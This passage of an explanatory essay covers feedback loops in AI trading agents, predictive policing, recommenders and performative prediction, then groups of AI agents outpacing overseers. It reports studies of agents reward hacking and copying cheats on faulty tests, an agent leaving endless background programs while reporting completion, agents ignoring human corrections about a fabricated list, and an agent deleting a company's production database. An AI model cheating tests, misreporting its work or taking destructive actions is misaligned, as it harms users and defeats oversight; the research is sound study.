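| Random variation added to each agent's views | Up to 12% worse |
| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' total daily trading when it is heavy | 35% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Spread sales, a cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

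The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and its cap applied on only 0.7% of days. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents holding a tenth of the market, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points without the combination and by 2.5 points with it. In the slower fall of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and were buying again before the bottom.

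*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also favours a hard cap on agents' total orders, but it treats a variety of models as a real defence. It focuses on the risk that every agent on a shared model takes a single irreversible action. Kohli's result for an error in one company's model also supports variety as a defence, so whether variety helps depends on the type of failure.

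### Identical investors that disagree

AI agents that share a model do not always make the same decision. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. A strong fund can survive even if every investor withdraws, and a weak one fails whatever they do. If the fund is between these extremes, withdrawing makes sense only if the others withdraw.

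One group of investors used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error and keeps a running score for each action. They all withdrew, even from strong funds. Each failure they experienced lowered the score for staying, whereas withdrawing always paid a small amount, so they learned to avoid a risk that was often worth taking.

Investors based on language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When a fund was of middling strength, some withdrew and others stayed, in an unpredictable split, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Their written reasoning contained different guesses about what the others would do. When each investor got its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their guesses converged and they acted alike. The two kinds of investor had the same goals, so how investors decide can by itself determine whether a run starts.

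### Could AI traders steady a market?

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a share whose true value went from $100 to $120 and then to $90. When language-model agents had correct information, the price followed the true value more closely as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This held for all three models tested. The agents bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high, which is a balancing loop. Their agreement helped because they agreed on the correct value.

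But the researchers had given the agents that value. When every agent also read commentary claiming that the value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error at full AI participation rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders.

Variety might protect a market from such shared mistakes. If some agents sell after a fall and others buy, the loop gain drops, and enough buyers would shrink the fall. Wang and Saxena's mixed agents limited the 2010-sized fall to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, but that was still deeper than the 9.2% without agents. Giving agents different investor personalities cut the rate of headline crashes to 4% with 200 DeepSeek agents, but with 400 the market still crashed every time. It also introduced momentum traders, who sell when prices fall, so even Luna's agents now deepened the 2010-sized fall, to 12.7%. Variety helps when agents respond differently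 to falling prices, and different brands or personalities don't guarantee that.

### What a simulated market leaves out

A simulation can show that a mechanism works under stated assumptions, but its crash rate depends heavily on those assumptions. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated Bitcoin market 500 times and got crashes in 17.6% of runs. When they used vaguer assumptions about how traders behave and kept everything else the same, the rate was 0.8%. They limit their causal claims to the simulator.

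The figure of 400 agents depends just as much on its setting. With 200 agents in Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the number of traders who buy below $100 cut the rate of headline crashes from 93% to zero. Nobody knows how many such buyers would turn up in a real panic. Real buyers also don't know a share's true value, and might wait to find out whether a headline is true. Professional traders might learn to expect the agents' sales and be ready to buy, or they might sell first and make the fall worse. Neither Wang and Saxena's market nor Kohli's model includes such traders, and Kohli's agents follow rules instead of running on language models.

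Wang and Saxena's agents mostly drew on a table of earlier answers instead of deciding live, but this does not appear to explain their result. When Luna made every decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, the same rate as in the original runs.

### How far firms let agents trade

Large trading firms keep language models away from the final decision. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, reported in *AI in Trading* (2026) that AI in wholesale markets mostly supplies forecasts to larger systems that people supervise, and that it knew of no generative AI trading directly. Limits on prices, order sizes and positions work outside the AI, so a faulty model cannot override them. In October, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full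 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

Ordinary investors can already have AI agents trade for them. In late May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, which can trade without a person approving each order, according to The Information. Each agent can spend only the money in a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July and, according to Wang and Saxena, more than 150,000 by September. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* notes that Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services.

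Wang and Saxena found that 1,500 agents could reliably crash a simulated market five times as deep as their original one. Those 1,500 agents equal about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and make decisions the way one model does. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, which would stop one enormous order but not 1,500 customers each selling 300 shares.

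### Breeden's speech

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed these risks at a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she worries that AI agents could respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers and so amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

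She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. In trading, the delay from human approval could itself be useful. If 400 customers had to approve their agents' sales, some would answer within a minute and others hours later, which would spread the orders out. But approval would add little protection if customers gave it immediately every time. Requiring it would also take away much of the speed that firms want from agents.

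The Bank of England is studying how an agent's design affects herding, in a simulation run with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison of portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow rules. Breeden said such work could also explore whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce a plan to build them.

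## Recommenders and other systems that learn from data they shaped

A recommender is a program that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products each person sees. It usually works in a cycle. The program ranks items by how likely the person seems to click on them or keep watching. People can respond only to the items they see. The platform adds their responses to the training data, the examples the program learns from, so the data contains more evidence in favour of items at the top of the ranking than of items nobody saw. The next ranking then favours those top items even more.

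This cycle can distort what the program learns about people even if they don't change. It can also change them, since someone who sees a lot of chess videos may come to like chess more.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software provides the simplest case of distorted data. It uses past records to forecast where crime will happen, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find go into the records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this process as drawing coloured balls from an urn.

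Suppose a town has two districts with equal crime, but its records start with six crimes in the north and four in the south. Each day the town's only officer picks a past record at random and patrols the district it came from. In either district, the officer finds a crime on half of all visits. Over 100 days, the officer will spend about 60 days in the north and 40 in the south, and add about 30 northern and 20 southern crimes to the records. The totals will then be about 36 and 24, so the north will still have 60% of the recorded crime. However long this goes on, no one can tell from these records that the districts have equal crime, because each count depends on how often the officer went there.

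In any real run, the north's share varies by chance, especially early on, when each new record has a large effect. Ensign and colleagues show that the share eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting records rather than on crime.

If the crime rates differ at all, one district's share of the patrols approaches 100%, even if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. But the proof is about infinite time, and the approach can be extremely slow because each new record changes the shares less as records pile up. If both districts start with ten records and luck plays no part, the district with the 11% rate needs about 37 years of daily patrols to reach a 60% share, and about nine billion years to reach 90%.

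The feedback acts much faster when forecasting software deletes old records. The researchers tested this in a simulation that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Of the two districts with the most past records, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation converged on sending all of them there. The inputs imply that the odds of a patrol going to the busier district double about every nine months, which is a loop gain of only about 1.0025 per one-day cycle.

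Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, in proportion to how often police go to each district. In the town example, the officer spends 60% of days in the north, so the town drops 60% of the 30 new northern records and keeps 12. It drops 40% of the 20 new southern records and also keeps 12. The remaining new records correctly show equal crime in the two districts. A police force could do this without changing the software, because the correction only filters the software's input. When the researchers tried it on a simulated version of PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, the forecasts remained noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

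Crimes that residents report weaken the loop too, since people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland district 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, they will find less of it where they go most, which creates a balancing loop. The study shows what such software could do under stated assumptions, but has no field data on the software's effects in any city.

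### When people's interests change too

Ensign's group held the crime rates fixed, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a person's interests as changing in response to what a recommender shows. It represents interest in an item as a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking. An interest is degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

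In the simplest model of this feedback, each showing of an item multiplies the person's interest in it by a loop gain of 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.02, the interest doubles after 35 showings, and if *k* is slightly negative, it fades.

They also prove two results for interests that change partly at random, if the platform keeps showing the item forever. One is that the interest will eventually pass any limit, provided it always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is so weak that even a person who usually gets bored would meet it. A long enough run of luck would eventually carry their interest past any limit, though the wait could be longer than a lifetime.

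An interest runs away permanently only if three further conditions hold: a strong interest keeps growing on average by at least some fixed amount, a strong dislike keeps deepening in the same way, and no single change is too large. People who tire of a subject don't meet these conditions. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends mostly on how people react to repetition, which needs to be tested in experiments.

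A recommender can't change how a person reacts to an item, but it controls how often each item appears, and therefore how fast the person's interests change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a person choosing among 100 items, five at a time, with five different recommenders. The recommender that always showed the items with the strongest effect on the person's interest got the most clicks in the long run and drove interests to extremes fastest. The one that picked items at random did so slowest. The four that did not pick at random all soon narrowed to the same handful of items. Each click moved an interest by a fixed step in this simulation, so interests became more extreme at a steady rate rather than exponentially.

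Adding a little randomness to an accurate recommender sped up the drift, because it found items with a stronger pull than those already at the top. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. The best remedy was continual exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to be recommended repeatedly. Video platforms have plenty of new videos, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and new categories appear much more slowly.

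### Retraining and loop gain

A bank that predicts a customer may default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome being predicted. The bank will then retrain its model on data that includes the extra defaults. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

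Their theorem uses three quantities. The first, sensitivity (*ε*), is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. They measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of data into another.

The loss is a score of the model's errors that training reduces. Its smoothness, *β*, is the most its slope can change when the data or the model's settings move by one unit. If *β* is high, a small shift in the data can change the retrained model a lot. Strong convexity, *γ*, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If *γ* is high, the same shift in the data moves the model less, just as a ball in a steeper bowl moves less when the bowl tilts.

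If the bank retrains two different models, each on the data that model produced, the distance between the new models is at most *εβ*/*γ* times the distance between the old ones. When this ratio is below one, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. At a ratio of 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to that stable model.

The ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. A ratio above one removes the guarantee but does not prove that the loop will run away. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles, including one where the model flips between two extremes forever. A traffic app could do something similar by sending everyone to whichever road was quiet the day before.

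In an example based on their simplest case, suppose 70% of a group succeed at something without any forecast, and a forecast moves the true rate by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. A model trained on the old data forecasts 70%, which raises the true rate to 75%. After retraining, it forecasts 75%, and the rate rises to 76.25%. The loop gain is 0.25, and with repeated retraining the forecast settles at about 76.7%.

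The settled forecast is exactly right, since 76.7% of the group now succeed. Checking the forecasts against the results would reveal no error, although the forecasts themselves had raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points. Performative loops are hard to spot because a model can pass the usual tests of accuracy when its predictions have changed the outcomes to match them.

Minimising long-run error would move the forecast even further. In this example, assuming a mirror-image group that succeeds 30% of the time, a forecast of 90% for the first group gives the smallest average squared error. That forecast raises the group's true rate to 80%, and an outcome that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 76.7% of the time. An optimiser could therefore learn to make people more predictable even if nobody asked it to.

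Data that don't react to the model weaken the loop. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the ratio is proportional to the share of the data that reacts, so a ratio of 1.5 falls to 0.9 if 40% of the data don't react. Calls from residents have a similar effect in the policing model.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real platform. Operators generally don't know how their data would respond to a different model, so they can't calculate the sensitivity. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover most modern recommenders. Researchers have to measure whether these systems amplify anything.

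### Eight versions of one music chart

This feedback is hard to measure mainly because a real platform has only one history. If a song becomes a hit, nobody can rerun the year to see whether it would have become one without its early lead. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by creating several histories at once.

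The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

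In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. One experiment showed the songs in random positions on a grid, and another listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column, which is in effect a very simple recommender that learns from every download.

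But people's own tastes limited how much an early lead could help a song. The researchers measured quality by a song's popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The loop's effect might be larger in the real world, as the researchers suspect, because their participants took part only once, couldn't discuss the songs and saw no marketing.

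### Feed experiments on Facebook and X

It is less clear that ranking changes people's political views. In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

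Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment in both directions, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

Around 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Across all such questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Their party loyalties and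 feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

Switching off the ranked feed changed none of these views among people who had already been using it. The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed too, and the chronological feeds of those who switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who did not.

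This may be a case of hysteresis, in which removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. Hysteresis would also explain why Meta's users didn't change when they lost their ranked feeds. The asymmetry remained after the researchers weighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits. But people who chose the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

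The X experiment supports one part of a reinforcing loop, in which recommendations change whom people follow and therefore what they see later. It doesn't show that the loop's gain is above one. To show that, the researchers would have had to measure whether each round of new follows led to a larger round, but they surveyed people only before and after the experiment.

Other studies show that a ranking can favour hostile material at a given moment. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and readers said these tweets made them feel worse about those opponents.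 Readers did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed affected how people felt about the other party.

A ranking with a constant bias can do harm without a runaway loop. If it always shows 20% more hostile posts than people would choose, the excess stays at 20%. The remedy would be to change the ranking rule, which would be less urgent than stopping a runaway loop.

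### Audits of YouTube

A common story about YouTube describes a runaway loop in which the recommender offers slightly more extreme videos, the viewer's taste shifts to match, and the next videos go further. Testing this story requires separating the recommender's effect from what viewers would have watched anyway.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that copied real people. For each of 125 viewers, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions. Of those three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

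On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was widest for people who had watched the most far-right videos. It did not grow or shrink as the bots followed more recommendations, so there was no sign of a runaway loop.

The researchers also had bots with a far-right history switch to moderate news. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, regardless of the history's length. They lingered on the homepage, and did so longer for bots with longer histories. This suggests that YouTube's part of the loop tends to fade unless the viewer keeps choosing such videos.

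Bots have no tastes, so they can't be used to find out whether people's tastes change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this other part of the loop in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos in a row. For some participants, three of every four suggestions took the same side as the last video, and for others the suggestions were evenly split.

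The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and again found no substantial change in attitudes.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises most of its viewers. They don't rule out slower effects, since each participant watched for only 15 to 30 minutes. An attitude that grew by 1% a week would double in about 16 months, and no experiment this short could detect that growth. Nor do they rule out effects on a small group of susceptible people. The bot study also doesn't show how the recommender behaved before YouTube changed it in 2019.

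Other studies also found little or no increase in extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite many months of real browsing records in which people's viewing of radical videos did not rise, on average, over time or with session length. Liu and colleagues describe an audit by Haroon and others in which videos grew slightly more extreme as automated accounts followed the suggestions. The audit's measure of a video's politics was based on who shared it on Twitter, which may be unreliable for videos that few people shared.

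YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, seems to respond strongly to small signals. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), bots that differed only in how long they watched, from 3 to 60 seconds, received very different videos, and the differences lasted. This sensitivity doesn't have to lead towards politics, since bots in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) that started with videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election soon received mostly unrelated entertainment.

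### How this differs from a market crash

In the crash of May 2010, everyone could see the price falling, but it was hard to act within seconds. A recommender's feedback loop takes days or months to complete a cycle, so people have plenty of time to act once they know what is wrong. They spend most of the response time noticing the harm and working out its cause.

These loops can grow slowly. In the simulated Oakland patrols, the odds of going to the busier district doubled every nine months, so by the time-budget formula a tenfold rise would take about two and a half years. The X experiment ended in September 2023, and its results appeared in *Nature* nearly two and a half years later, in February 2026. If a loop grew at the patrols' rate, a careful study of it could take up the whole time budget before anyone decided how to respond. The platform might also have changed its ranking by then,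 so the results might no longer apply.

Attribution is also harder than in a market, where investors can compare a share's price with what they think the company is worth. There is no agreed figure for how many people should like chess or distrust a politician. Researchers need a comparison group to distinguish a recommender's effect from other changes in public opinion, and after years of use by billions of people, few suitable groups remain. If the recommender's effects persist after it is switched off (hysteresis), switching it off for some users won't recreate such a group.

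The operator's incentives also differ. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute and wanted its router to stop, whereas a platform may earn more as its loop grows. In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut their use of the site, and the posts they saw had several times as many likes. Clicks are a proxy for what users want, much as bottles were a proxy for what the owner of Wiener's factory wanted, but the platform can sell advertising against clicks that its users regret. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold.

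Still, platforms don't always gain from reinforcing the feedback loop. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that asking users about individual posts and using the answers in the ranking can keep users coming back. When the researchers re-sorted their participants' tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the resulting feeds were less angry and less hostile. These feeds may also have contained more posts that people already agreed with, so a ranking that learned from such answers could create its own, milder feedback loop.

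## Groups of AI agents acting faster than their overseers

A recommender system's feedback loop depends on how people respond, so each cycle takes days or months. When AI agents read and build on each other's work, a cycle can take minutes, and many can pass overnight before anyone checks.

Overseers can fall behind a group of agents when an agent reacts to its own earlier output, when agents copy one another, or when the agents do more than people can review. A backlog of unreviewed work can build up without any feedback loop, and breaking a loop would not clear it.

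### An agent and its own output

In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The agent's earlier output is also part of that text. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the danger of this feedback in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. When a model rewrote its own social media posts to attract more engagement, the posts also became more toxic.

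An error can also persist without growing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one example from the paper, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The mistake stayed about the same size from step to step, which corresponds to a loop gain of one. An AI model did the labelling, with high confidence in fewer than half of its labels. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

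In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One agent, Flux, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. Another agent, Ash, was told to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and stopped after about three minutes. But when told to update a file and monitor it, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Those programs could run forever, but their activity would not grow.

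### Nine days of messages

One of the researchers then told Ash and Flux to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

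Each message drew one reply, so the loop gain was one. The traffic averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour, which a person could have read in a minute or two. The exchange was slow enough for a person to stop, but nobody did, so it wasted computing resources for days.

If a third agent had been given the same instruction, every message would have received two replies, and the tenth round would have contained 1,024 messages. Like the booksellers' pricing rules, an instruction that is harmless between two agents can produce a runaway loop when someone adds another participant.

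Shapira and colleagues designed the test after a false alarm. The agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. A chat log full of quick replies can look like a loop even if the agents would have stopped by themselves.

### How cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence on agents that copy one another comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

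Every agent got a programming problem, usually with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

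Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may arise because some problems probably invite cheating more than others. Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which removes this difference. Adding one cheat to a record that had none raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. With GPT-5.6 Terra the share rose from 17% to 58%, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated most often to begin with, it rose from 44% to 96%.

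When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it presented the cheat as a teammate's. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even with nothing to copy: 70% did, against 32% of those who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

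Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only Luna, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Is the gain above one?

In a team of 16, one accepted cheat is visible to 15 teammates. If it raised cheating as much as the planted cheats did, it would lead to roughly 6 to 12 more cheats in the next round, depending on the model. A loop with a gain this high reaches its ceiling in one cycle. An overseer who checked after each round would find one cheat, then most of the team cheating, with no period of gradual growth in which to step in.

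Most agents in a large organisation would see only a few others' work. To model this, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. On one problem, 11% of these 191 agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none.

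Cheating grew from 11% to 30% of agents in three rounds, or by a factor of 1.4 a round, but this doesn't prove that the loop gain was above one, because a steady supply of new cheaters can raise the total even if the gain is lower. The initial 11% was 21 of 191 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have started cheating without seeing a cheat. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests a reason, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. If 11% of agents started cheating on their own in each round and the gain was 0.75, cheating would also reach 30% after three rounds, but would then level off at 44%.

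The neighbours' behaviour points to a higher gain. On average, about 4.5 of an agent's six neighbours were free to choose. If seeing a cheat raises their rate of cheating from 2% to 44%, one cheater leads to about 1.9 more in the next round. The 44% may overstate the effect of a single cheat, because it includes agents with several cheating neighbours. But in a separate experiment with six teammates and no labels, a single cheater was enough for 61 of 80 agents to cheat. So the gain on a problem like this is probably well above one while cheats are rare. It falls as cheating spreads, because more agents see several cheats at once and each agent can be converted only once. At rates of 44% and 2%, with cheaters scattered at random, cheating would level off at about 39%.

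On the networks' other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the gain was zero. The data support a runaway loop that quickly saturated, for one model on one problem. Two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical of agents' ordinary work.

### Corrections that come too late

Several of Vaid's experiments tested responses to a cheat that other agents could already see. The shares below come from different experiments with Luna, so small differences between rows mean little:

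| What agents saw along with the cheat | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An "accepted" label | 96% |
| An "accepted" label that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A verdict from an AI reviewer, almost always "rejected" | 34% |
| An "accepted" label and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| No label and the same warning | 20% |
| No label and two warnings | 2.5% |

The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it how to pass. A third of the agents that saw this code went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

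Warnings worked well before the system had accepted the cheat and poorly afterwards. In the networks, where nothing was labelled accepted, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. A late response can therefore lose most of its effect even if the number of cheaters has not grown.

Sometimes people notice a mistake at once and still cannot correct the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a second agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.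 Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

The false belief spread through copying, but it soon reached all four agents and could spread no further. The people watching already knew what was wrong, so a faster alarm would not have helped. The response failed at the last step, getting a correction to take effect.

### Oversight saturation

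Agents can also outrun their overseers without influencing each other. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents are too fast and too numerous for human reviewers to check their actions meaningfully. This differs from the saturation that ends a loop's growth, because the reviewers reach their limit while the agents keep acting.

Suppose a group of agents submits 600 actions an hour for approval and the reviewers can check 100 an hour, spending 36 seconds on each. The backlog grows by 500 an hour. After eight hours it holds 4,000 actions, or 40 hours of work. The backlog grows only linearly, but each new action waits longer for a response. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend only six seconds on each action.

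According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers who face constant requests come to approve them by reflex. They also tend to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, and over time they may lose the skills to judge it. This can happen long before a serious error gets through, so a record without incidents does not show that the reviewers are coping. The framework recommends slipping known errors into the queue to count how many the reviewers catch, and setting a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

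Reviewers could instead check a random sample. If they check one action in six, they will catch a recurring fault, such as a copied cheat, after about six occurrences on average, provided they recognise it. But a single irreversible action has a five in six chance of escaping review, and if the check happens afterwards, finding the action won't prevent the harm.

### Nine seconds in April

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did this with a single command, which the founder, Jer Crane, said took nine seconds. An older full backup survived, but NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that it was three months old and that customers had to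 start rebuilding their bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours, which is 12,000 times as long as the deletion took.

One command caused all the damage, so this was not a feedback loop, in which each action makes the next larger or faster. Slowing the agent down would not have helped much, because even if the deletion had taken nine minutes, someone would still have had to be watching that command to stop it.

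The cloud provider later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* explains that the provider already allowed 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. The provider has since extended the 48-hour window to software requests, so people now have two days to notice a mistaken deletion, even though an agent can still request one instantly.

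### Nine days in July

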